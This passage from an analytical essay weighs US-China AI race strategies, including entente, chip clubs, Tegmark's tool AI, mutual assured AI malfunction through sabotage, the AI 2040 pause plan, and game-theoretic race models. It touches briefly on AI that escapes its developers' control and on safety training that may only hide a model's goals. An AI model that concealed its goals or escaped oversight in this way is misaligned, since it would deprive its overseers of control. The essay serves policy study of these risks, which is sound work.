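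The timing changed again in the autumn. According to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026), Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down in September, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed. The French journal Le Grand Continent published a translation and asked whether he was changing his doctrine. On December 6, he said that the United States should pause only if China did too. He called the chances of that "very low" but added "we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026).

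In January Amodei saw no way to convince China to stop. By December he still expected to fail but thought it was worth trying, and he did not ask for a two-year lead first. This departs from the strategy of winning first and negotiating later, but he has kept the rest of that strategy. His September essay still asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that in December he doubted a halt would last and preferred broader measures, including chip controls and limits on distillation. China would therefore be negotiating a joint slowdown while the other side was trying to slow it down regardless of the talks.

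### Could the Communist Party accept such an offer?

A passage in the January essay would make any deal harder to sell in Beijing. Amodei suggests that autocracy may be "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists, just as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution. He presents this as a stronger version of his position and doesn't fully commit to it. But elsewhere in the essay he wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who had also read about the uncensorable Popović would conclude that the people offering the deal hoped the Party would fall.

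Hostility of this kind does not always prevent agreements. Richard Nixon visited Mao Zedong in 1972, when Washington still recognized the government in Taiwan as the government of all China, and the United States and China worked together against the Soviet Union for years afterwards. Amodei also does not speak for the US government, and a president could offer China much narrower terms. Even under the 2024 bargain, China would have to stop competing but would not have to hold elections.

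Mao, however, did not have to give up anything that kept him in power. He could deal with people who despised his government because he could still resist them. Under the entente bargain, China would give up competing in the technology that Amodei thinks will decide who can resist whom. Nuclear weapons might reassure the Party, but Amodei doubts they would deter a country with powerful AI. If he is right, the Party would have to rely on the goodwill of people who regard its rule as intolerable.

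The coalition could promise to leave China's political system alone, as Aschenbrenner proposes. Amodei would find this concession painful, because it means accepting the permanent repression he wants to prevent. He wants both to limit the race and to keep AI from entrenching dictators, but the more the coalition insists on the second goal, the harder it will be to get China to agree to the first. Of the three texts, the 2028 paper comes closest to separating the two goals, but it doesn't say whether a deal would protect the Party's rule.

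### Other versions of the club

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for a democratic coalition a few months before Amodei did. His Washington Post article *Who will control the future of AI?* (July 25, 2024) presented the future as a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. He told Axios (2024) that he wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition" and that Washington was not taking the matter seriously enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* lists his four proposals: better security, more infrastructure, coherent trade diplomacy for AI, and new ways to set global norms.

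None of the four is a deal in which China gives up the race. Altman's club is mostly a plan for getting ahead and bringing other countries along, with norms to come later. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* also noted an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. OpenAI, like Anthropic, stood to gain from much of what its chief executive asked for.

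Two weeks before Altman's article, O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, had proposed a club with much clearer terms. Cullen O'Keefe is a legal researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Members of his club would make three commitments:

1. They would regulate their own most advanced AI under common safety standards, aimed only at catastrophic risks.
2. They would share the benefits, especially with poorer countries. This could mean cheap access to models, computing capacity or cash.
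3. They would keep dangerous AI out of the hands of non-members, partly by denying them chips and cloud computing.

The commitments support each other. The benefits compensate members for accepting regulation, and the chip restrictions keep outsiders from gaining an advantage by ignoring the rules. Inspectors from a central organization would check on members, as would other members and national intelligence agencies. A country that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and models.

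The most important difference from the entente strategy is that the United States would have to follow the rules too. This partly solves the commitment problem, because China would not have to rely entirely on American promises, but the club would find it very hard to expel its strongest member. In principle, allies could punish the United States by restricting its supply of chips. O'Keefe notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines and that Taiwan's TSMC makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips. But Taiwan and the Netherlands rely on the United States for protection, so they would be reluctant to try. O'Keefe also concedes that governments may be more willing to regulate private companies than their own military projects.

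He leaves open whether only democracies should be members. If China built an independent chip industry, he writes, the club would be much weaker without China, and the two sides might have to cooperate despite their differences, as Cold War rivals did.

The threat to withhold chips is strongest while China cannot make its own. Amodei himself thinks that will last only a few years. A coalition that spends those years extending its AI lead may have better models when it makes its offer, but it will have less to threaten China with. Waiting would strengthen its position only if the AI lead became decisive before the chip advantage ran out. If that is uncertain, there is a good case for offering China membership early.

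### Tegmark's alternative

Tegmark replied to Amodei's 2024 essay soon afterward in *The Hopium Wars*. He calls the race a suicide race because he thinks developers are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to learning to control it. In his view, "scaling quickly" would therefore very probably produce an AGI that nobody can control. He predicts an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother.

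He does not think companies' safety work comes close to solving the problem. Much of it trains models not to say harmful things, and he doubts that this changes their goals. He compares it to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds a related problem in Amodei's September essay. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong. Supporters of the strategy answer that the buffer is meant to provide time to solve this problem. It helps only if a year or two of extra work is enough, and nobody knows whether it is.

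Tegmark instead proposes developing, as fast as possible, "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals. He thinks such tools could provide nearly everything people want from AI, including new medicines and safer cars, and that AGI can wait a couple of decades if necessary.

National safety standards would separate the two. Regulators would demand more evidence for more dangerous products, as they already do with drugs and aircraft. By Tegmark's figures, a jet engine must have a failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour. Developers would have to give a similar numerical guarantee before building an AGI. Because nobody can give that guarantee today, the standards would amount to a pause on AGI.

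In the first step of this plan, each government would adopt the standards to protect itself from its own companies, just as each already tests drugs for its own citizens' sake, so China would not have to trust the United States. Once both had adopted them, they would have a reason to harmonize their rules and press other countries to follow, a result Tegmark calls a détente.

The comparison with drugs is limited because a dangerous drug approved in China would mostly harm Chinese people and give Americans no reason to approve it too, whereas an AGI that China built and controlled would make China more powerful and give the United States a great deal to fear. The plan therefore depends on both governments believing that control is impossible for now. A government that thought it had a 70 percent chance of controlling an AGI, and suspected that its rival thought the same, would be strongly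 tempted to build one. Tegmark's plan would need a way to verify that neither side was cheating, which his essay does not provide.

The line between a tool and an AGI is also hard to draw. A model that people use to repair software can often find ways to break into it, and companies get both abilities by making the same general model more capable. A regulator would have to decide when a useful tool had become too general to control, and the most profitable products would be close to that line.

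### Which catastrophe is more likely?

A defender of the entente strategy can accept most of what Tegmark says about the danger of losing control to machines and still disagree with him. A slowdown in the democracies could let China's government get powerful AI first, which might lead to permanent authoritarian rule, and that would be a catastrophe too.

A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* calls this the crux, and guesses that Amodei sees a 5 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe from AI but a 50 to 75 percent chance of permanent authoritarianism if nobody acts to prevent it. Amodei has not endorsed the second estimate, but the numbers help show why people disagree. Suppose the strategy would cut the chance of permanent tyranny from 50 percent to 25 percent. If tyranny and losing control of AI are equally bad, the strategy is worth pursuing even if racing adds 20 percentage points to the chance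 of losing control. Someone who agrees about the danger of racing but thinks the chance of tyranny is only 10 percent would reject the strategy, because it could prevent at most 10 points of risk.

The two catastrophes may not be equally bad. Human extinction would be final, while dictatorships have always ended eventually. Amodei answers that they ended because dictators depended on other people, and AI could end that dependence. AI could plausibly prevent revolts and mutinies this way, but it is less clear that it would prevent rulers from dying, quarreling over the succession or deciding to reform.

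It's also unclear how much either plan would reduce the risk of tyranny. A two-year American lead might stop China from dominating other countries, but it would not stop the Party from using less advanced AI to control its own people. It could also make a dictatorship in the winning country more likely, which is why Amodei wants limits on democratic governments. Tegmark's standards would not help much either. Facial recognition cameras, software that reads private messages and drones that follow orders could all pass a safety test designed to prevent loss of control, because a government can control them.

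## The argument that a bid for superiority provokes sabotage

Amodei and Tegmark disagree about what would happen after someone won the race. Other critics doubt that China would let the United States win it. They accept the premise that superintelligence would be decisive, and ask how a well-informed rival would respond.

Two papers develop this argument in different ways. *The Manhattan Trap* is by Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of Oxford. *Superintelligence Strategy* is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Both papers oppose a crash program like the one the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended in *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024).

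### Why the case for racing is also a case for stopping the racer

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would be decisive, and that governments understand the stakes and put their own survival first, because the argument for racing needs both assumptions. But if the United States has to race because a Chinese superintelligence would leave it helpless, China has the same reason to fear an American one. They point out that Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" gives China and Russia clear reason to worry.

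China would have to act before the American system was finished. Katzke and Futerman think it might try a limited attack, with cyber operations or conventional weapons, and bet that Washington would not start a nuclear war over data centers. Having limited options could make an attack more likely, because a government can tell itself that the fighting will stay small. They cite a war game about AI races in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, since players lose nothing by starting a war in a game.

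They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not realize what superintelligence means. In that case, they say, the United States has nobody to race against.
- The United States might hide how far it had got. They think this is unlikely to work, because power use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers would all give the project away.
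- China might think it had a good chance of winning. It would then have less reason to attack, but the race would be so close that the leader would have no buffer for safety.

Katzke and Futerman dismiss the first of these too quickly, because Washington might want a head start over a rival that does not yet see the stakes but probably will.

If China can steal American research, it keeps pace and the lead disappears. But stopping the theft would take away China's easiest way of keeping up, which makes force more attractive. Aschenbrenner's plan begins with locking down the labs, and by this argument, doing that well could bring on the crisis. Tight security also tends to concentrate a project in a few guarded places, which makes it easier to destroy in one attack.

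### Two dangers that would remain without a war

The second danger the paper describes is that the winner loses control of its own system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that the danger is worse if superintelligence is decisive. A system that could defeat the armies of great powers could also defeat those of the country that built it. Loss of control would also be more likely. A lead becomes decisive only if abilities jump very quickly, since rivals would otherwise keep up or intervene, and a sudden jump leaves developers little time to adapt their safety methods.

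Supporters of the strategy would answer that the buffer is there to allow months of safety checks. But those months would also give China time to attack, while the American project was visibly close to completion but could not yet protect anyone.

The third danger is to the winner's political system. The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Amodei shares this worry, so he wants strict limits on what democracies do with AI. Katzke and Futerman add that a race makes such limits harder to set, because the project has to move fast and in secret. They doubt that a superintelligence built that way would leave liberal democracy intact, even if the United States won.

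### Would both countries rather stop?

A common reply is that all this may be true and the race will happen anyway, because each country does better by racing whatever the other one does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think it is the wrong model. In their view the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other is racing. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

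| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| United States races | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Let *p* be the probability that China is holding back. The United States can expect 10*p* if it also holds back, and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it races. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine. This supports the paper's conclusion that even quite poor inspections could be good enough.

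The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for winning alone. The number is low because the winner has risked war, loss of control and a coup. Someone who expects an American victory to go fairly well might put it at 9, and the United States would then need to be more than 50 percent sure of China's restraint to justify its own. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust is enough. The table shows that the argument with Amodei is mostly about how good victory would be, but it doesn't settle that argument.

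States may also race even when they know that racing could kill everyone. In one of the paper's examples, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. If they don't, they see a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which they consider as bad as losing control, so they go ahead. An agreement would change their minds only if it reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

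Inspections are the obvious way to do that, but they can reveal military secrets as well as cheating. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control works best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and is not spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, since it would need the largest data centers and no business would depend on it yet.

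This looks less convincing now than it did when the paper was written. The most advanced systems are commercial products or the next versions of them. An inspector would have to distinguish a training run for next year's product from a bid for dominance, and one run might be both. The paper acknowledges that control would be harder if developers could train superintelligence across many sites or with much less compute.

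### How sabotage is supposed to keep the peace

*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the same fear but expects it to be stabilizing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state bids for dominance, its rivals will disable the project. Since every state knows this, none has much reason to try. The paper argues that the AI powers are already in this position, because an advanced AI project is relatively easy to sabotage.

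The threats escalate from spying to covert sabotage and then open cyberattacks, with physical strikes on data centers among the most severe. A government would presumably start with the mildest step that might work.

The threat of sabotage can keep the peace only if several conditions hold. Each side must be able to see roughly what the other is building, and to disable it in time. The leader must know which projects would provoke an attack, and must expect its rivals to leave it alone if it avoids those projects. The victim must be able to tell a limited attack from the start of a general war. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear to each other, and that companies build data centers far from cities.

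The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas under MAIM a government has to attack first, based on a guess about what an unfinished system will be able to do.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that satellites may miss the most important progress, because a better training method needs no new building. The usual reply is that spies will detect it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Rodriguez in 2025 that security experts at the big labs assume China has probably already penetrated the labs. If the experts are right, Beijing may be fairly well informed. But better security at American labs would then make deterrence less stable, because a rival that cannot see their progress has to assume the worst.

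It is also hard to say which advance should trigger sabotage, because models improve step by step and no single release is obviously a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his coauthors worry most about AI that carries out AI research without people, but this is a matter of degree, since AI already writes much of the code at leading companies. Defenders can reply that nuclear powers have never said exactly what would make them fire, and that this uncertainty makes everyone careful, but it is less reassuring when the threat is to strike first.

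Companies could also spread their computing across many sites. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A defender of the sabotage argument might answer that the biggest data centers are still conspicuous and that an attacker needs only to cause a delay.

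However, sabotage may only delay AI progress. *Against racing to AGI* finds it implausible that deterrence would halt progress permanently, though it might hold back the most advanced systems for a while. In the best-known precedent, a cyberattack that came to light in 2010 and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The attack did not start a war, and Iran kept enriching. A year's delay could still be valuable if governments used it to negotiate.

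The Iranian case is a much less useful guide to escalation, because Iran was far weaker than the countries that attacked it. A Chinese attack on data centers in Texas would be an attack on a nuclear power. Defenders reply that deterrence works because both sides fear what would follow an attack. But that fear might make China hesitate to attack, and an American president who expected it to hesitate might carry on building.

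*Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence is useful despite the danger of escalation, because it slows both countries down. Deterrence may be especially worth considering if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive lead is near.

### Does Beijing believe any of this?

Both papers assume a rival that takes superintelligence seriously. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were aiming to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, not to build artificial general intelligence. In November, jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese AI companies were coming to believe in general intelligence but not in superintelligence.

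The official view may be starting to shift. On November 16, 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may reflect only the journal's view.

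If China's leaders do not believe that superintelligence is near, they are probably not planning to bomb data centers to prevent it, which is a good reason to doubt that MAIM describes the current situation. But their disbelief does not help the case for winning first, because a government that does not believe in superintelligence will not give up much to be protected from it. Beijing may become convinced only when an American system does something extraordinary, and by then it would have very little time to decide how to respond.

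Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that China needs to be properly scared. How China responds depends on what its leaders fear. If they fear that nobody can control superintelligence, they have a reason to stop building it and to want everyone else to stop. If they mainly fear an America that can control it, they have a reason to build faster or to sabotage the American project. A large American lead does more to create fear of America than fear that superintelligence can't be controlled.

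### What China could do short of war

Theft is the option with the most obvious payoff. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who had recently joined OpenAI's board and was speaking as a private citizen. Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year. He wants labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and American labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. China would then have the system without having built it, and the United States would have lost its lead.

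China could also disrupt the supply of chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China claims Taiwan as its territory. Without invading, China could have its coast guard stop ships bound for the island and describe this as a customs inspection. Shipping companies and insurers might then stay away on their own. China could also apply pressure by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need, as it did in 2025 during its trade dispute with the United States.

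American chip controls somewhat reduce the harm China would do to itself by putting this pressure on Taiwan. If Chinese companies relied on Taiwan's best chips, interrupting the supply would damage China's own AI industry. The more completely the United States cuts those companies off, the less they have to lose. China would still suffer heavily from lost trade and sanctions, and it would risk a war with the United States, so the controls alone are unlikely to determine what it does.

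A blockade would also work slowly. American companies would still have the chips in their data centers, and they own more than Chinese companies do. Losing new supplies could keep the lead from growing over a year or two, but it would do little to stop a system three months from completion. China would have to act early, before it could be sure it was losing. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making more AI chips in the United States, which would eventually weaken this form of pressure, but Beijing would know its leverage was running out while the new factories were being built.

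China could take any of these steps without matching American AI. Together they make a country that knows it is losing less likely to quietly accept the terms it is offered, although they also give it things to trade away in a negotiation.

### Seeking terms before anyone has a decisive lead

Katzke and Futerman want a treaty that bans only superintelligence projects. They expect it to need little enforcement, since both sides would understand that cheating would restart a race neither wants. They see a lack of political will as a bigger obstacle than technology.

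The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that Kokotajlo leads, has published a much more detailed proposal. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* came out in July 2026 and describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation in the form of a story, not a forecast. The United States makes wise decisions throughout, while other countries behave as the authors think they really would. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explain the main steps:

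1. Countries declare their computing power and stop all new training runs while they negotiate.
2. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down the existing ones. The authors estimate that they could find 98.5 percent.
3. The chips go to licensed data centers, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop.
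4. Training resumes under a limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. Companies have to reveal their algorithms, but they do not publish the finished models.
5. In the mid-2030s, progress pauses at about the level of the most brilliant people. These systems then work on making more powerful AI safe.

Plan A assumes that China will cheat as much as it can, and calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This is one reason it gives for not letting the deal last too long. Another is that such agreements tend to collapse. Alexander cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and the START treaties between the United States and Russia, the last of which expired in 2026.

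The plan even includes a form of sabotage. China would build its new data centers in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each country could quickly seize the other's machines, so the owner would destroy them first. The plan's term for this is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". It is a more orderly version of MAIM, because both sides agree in advance on what will happen to the chips and nobody has to bomb another country's territory.

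In the Plan A scenario, China agrees to the deal partly because it is losing. The United States is well ahead by 2029 and has a large advantage in chips, so an enforced tie suits China better than continuing to race. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* concludes that a treaty would be harder to get if the United States lost its lead. Plan A is therefore consistent with Aschenbrenner and Amodei's view that an American lead can get China to negotiate, but it differs on how to use that lead. Under Plan A, the United States makes its offer while China can still punish a broken promise, and then gives up most of the lead in exchange for China's restraint.

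Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by offering it access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, the concessions Americans are most likely to reject. But a deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Friedman also thinks that data centers held hostage invite a pre-emptive attack. *AI 2040* itself expects the leading AI companies to oppose the plan, because without it power would concentrate in their hands.

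Improving algorithms are also a problem. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wanted to keep the most dangerous research secret from everyone except the two governments. Another pointed out that, once somebody discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, either government could use it without the other knowing. Plan A includes measures to slow the search for better algorithms, but counting chips cannot rule out such a discovery.

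Other proposals differ mainly in how much they would stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would delay superintelligence until developers could build it safely. It acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead and that inspections might leak sensitive information. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, prefers a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two countries to trust each other. This pact would preserve more of the American lead, at least until a warning sign appeared.

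The AI Futures Project also has a "Plan B" in case there is no deal. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarizes it as sabotaging China's program and using the lead to work on safety. The leading country, like the one behind, could therefore choose sabotage, and a Chinese planner has to allow for that even during negotiations.

In late November 2026, Kokotajlo discussed these questions with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who thinks it is too early to pause. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil saw around a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance at more than 50 percent. They agreed that even a 20 percent chance called for a serious plan. Patel adds in the summary that the United States should "stop antagonizing China" if a global treaty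 will be needed. Salib also wants a mutual deal, but would have Washington threaten to throttle China to encourage one. Advocates of early negotiation still have to decide how much pressure to apply, and too much could make China doubt that the offer is real.

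## What race and bargaining models say about a lead

Researchers use formal models to study how a government might behave when it is losing an AI race, because nobody can observe this in advance. The models can show what would have to be true for an American lead to make China's leaders stop racing, though not what those leaders will actually do. Race models examine how careful the side that is ahead can be without losing its lead, while bargaining models examine whether the side that is falling behind accepts an offer or acts while it still can.

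### How much caution a lead can buy

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They described each team with three numbers:

- *Capability* is how good the team is at building AI.
- *Safety level* is how careful it is, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). This is also the probability that its AI works as intended and does not cause a disaster.
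- *Enmity* is how bad it would be to lose to the other side. At 0 the team does not care who wins. At 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins and the rival's AI works.

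Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. Call the gap between them *g*, the leader's safety level *s* and the trailing team's enmity *e*. The trailing team can do one of two things:

1. It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the trailing team then gets 1 − *e*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
2. It can overtake by taking fewer precautions. To make up for the gap, it needs a safety level just below *s* − *g*. Its AI then works with about that probability, so this is worth about *s* − *g*.

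Overtaking is better for the trailing team if *s* − *g* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *g*/*e*. The highest safety level at which the leader stays ahead is therefore *g*/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller. If the leader is more careful than that, the trailing team will reduce its own safety to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula, though they give every team the same enmity. The derivation shows that it is the trailing team's enmity that limits the leader.

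With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.2, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the trailing team a reason to overtake is 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5, the trailing team could overtake with a safety level just under 0.3. Overtaking would be worth about 0.3 to the trailing team, compared with 0.1 for letting the leader win. With a gap of 0.8, the leader can take every precaution. The table shows the leader's highest safety level for these and other cases.

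| | Gap 0.2 | Gap 0.4 | Gap 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Enmity 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Enmity 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The gap is the lead divided by the time full precautions would take. If they would take ten months, a two-month lead is a gap of 0.2. The leader could then spend two and a half months on safety when enmity is 0.8, and five months when it is 0.4. Both are longer than the lead, and so longer than the buffer in Amodei's argument, because the rival would have to take a large risk to exploit the delay.

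Supporters of winning first can point to the top two rows, where a wider gap brings the leader to full safety. Critics can point to the columns, which show the effect of enmity. If the United States doubled its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 in a way that also doubled China's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, it could be no more cautious than before. By the same arithmetic, halving China's enmity would help as much as doubling the lead.

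Dread does not remove the advantage of a large enough lead, however. Once the gap is above 1, the trailing team could not catch up even if it took no precautions, so the leader can be as careful as it likes. This result backs the supporters' claim that a big enough lead keeps the leader from being overtaken.

But the trailing team never stops racing in this model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) calculates that in the same case, with an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.8, the leader takes every precaution and the trailing team has a safety level of 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues can ignore the trailing team's low safety level because in their model only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness add to the risk, the race became more dangerous. That seems closer to the real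 situation, since a Chinese system that escaped control would be a problem for everyone even if an American one was ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe another model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which a wider gap lowers the risk if enmity is low but raises it if enmity is high. In that model, states can deploy risky technologies before anyone has won.

### Letting the other side see the gap

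The strategy depends on China's leaders seeing that they will not win, so it matters what happens when a rival learns how far behind it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which each state knows the other's capability with races in which each knows only its own.

Their model also allows for luck, so a state that performs slightly better is more likely to win but not certain to. They use "decisiveness" to mean how reliably a small advantage wins the race, whereas a decisive lead concerns what the winner can do afterwards. By their formula, an advantage of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 77 percent when it is 6, and 98 percent when it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners is more likely to win the race. AI that speeds up AI research could make a race more decisive.

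Learning the rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. Both states have less reason to cut corners if they discover that they are far apart, but they cut more if they discover that they are close. Averaged over all possible gaps, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness becomes more dangerous at a decisiveness of 6.

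So the United States would benefit from revealing a wide lead and keeping quiet about a narrow one. Beijing can work this out too, and would have reason to doubt American claims. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would think they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force did believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States sped up instead. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

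Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to secrecy, because the Soviets never proved their lead. But they also discuss Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched openly the same year, and the United States sped up then too. They attribute that response to the small gap, since the first American satellite followed within four months. This is consistent with the model, but in both cases a great power that thought it was behind raced harder. As an example of countries accepting that they were far behind, they cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but most of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons under it were not great powers.

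Proving a lead can also erase it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of Japan before its 1904 war with Russia. Russia refused to compromise because it expected to win easily. Japan had good reason to think otherwise, but Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply said so, and explaining the Japanese war plan would have helped Russia defeat it. The United States would have the same difficulty with, for example, a new way of breaking into Chinese military networks. Demonstrating it would convince China, but China could then fix the vulnerability.

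### Would either side pause?

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that both teams will build the AI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The states' choices depend on the gap between them, how much better winning is than losing, how certain they are about what superintelligence requires, and how bad they think losing control would be.

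If the two rivals are nearly level and fear each other more than they fear losing control of AI, both race. Widening the gap can change the frontrunner's choice without changing the laggard's. The frontrunner can pause because it will probably win anyway, but the laggard may then race to try to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. Both will pause only if each thinks losing control would be bad enough. Even then, in a middle range, they face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

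In this model, a lead therefore does more to make the United States cautious than to make China stop. Making losing less terrible also increases the room for a joint pause. The conclusion is convenient for two of the people who reached it, because they are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it.

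The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers more support for building a lead. Gan models a follower that is six months behind and gets about 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it and needs 12 months to close the gap, so the leader could pause for longer than its lead suggests.

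The timing of the leader's slowdown matters, though. Gan tested two safety rules that would slow the leader in the later stages while the follower kept racing. Both made the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raised the risk worldwide, because the follower could catch up when AI was already very capable.

Gan also examines a pause that both countries agree to. Their stocks of computing power double every six months during the pause, so cheating gets faster. At first, a follower working in secret would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader had stopped. After two years, it would need less than six. Each country has to be able to respond before the other's cheating succeeds, and the less time it has, the more it must spend on monitoring. In Gan's main example, the catch-up time falls below the critical level of 6.9 months in month 19, and the pause is then no longer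 worth the cost of monitoring. Halving that cost would extend the pause to almost month 32, while doubling it would rule out a deal from the start.

A lead in compute slows the follower's catch-up and makes the follower easier to deter. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This is evidence for bargaining before China has as many chips as the United States, although the numbers are assumptions, many of them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Joint control of new chips, which that group's Plan A includes, would also slow the follower's catch-up.

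The main example is much less informative about China's side of the problem. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. A country whose rival has more chips would worry that this time also shrinks as computing power grows, in which case the agreement fails sooner.

### Why a weakening state may act now

Race models include no treaties or sabotage. The commitment problem is more useful for judging whether China would take a deal. Fearon set it out in 1995, and Powell generalized it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

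Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 1 a year, such as influence in their region. Both value a share next year at 0.9 times the same share this year, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The two are evenly matched today, but one is about to become much stronger.

The weakening side can take preventive action now. It can expect half of the 10, less a cost of 1, which leaves 4.

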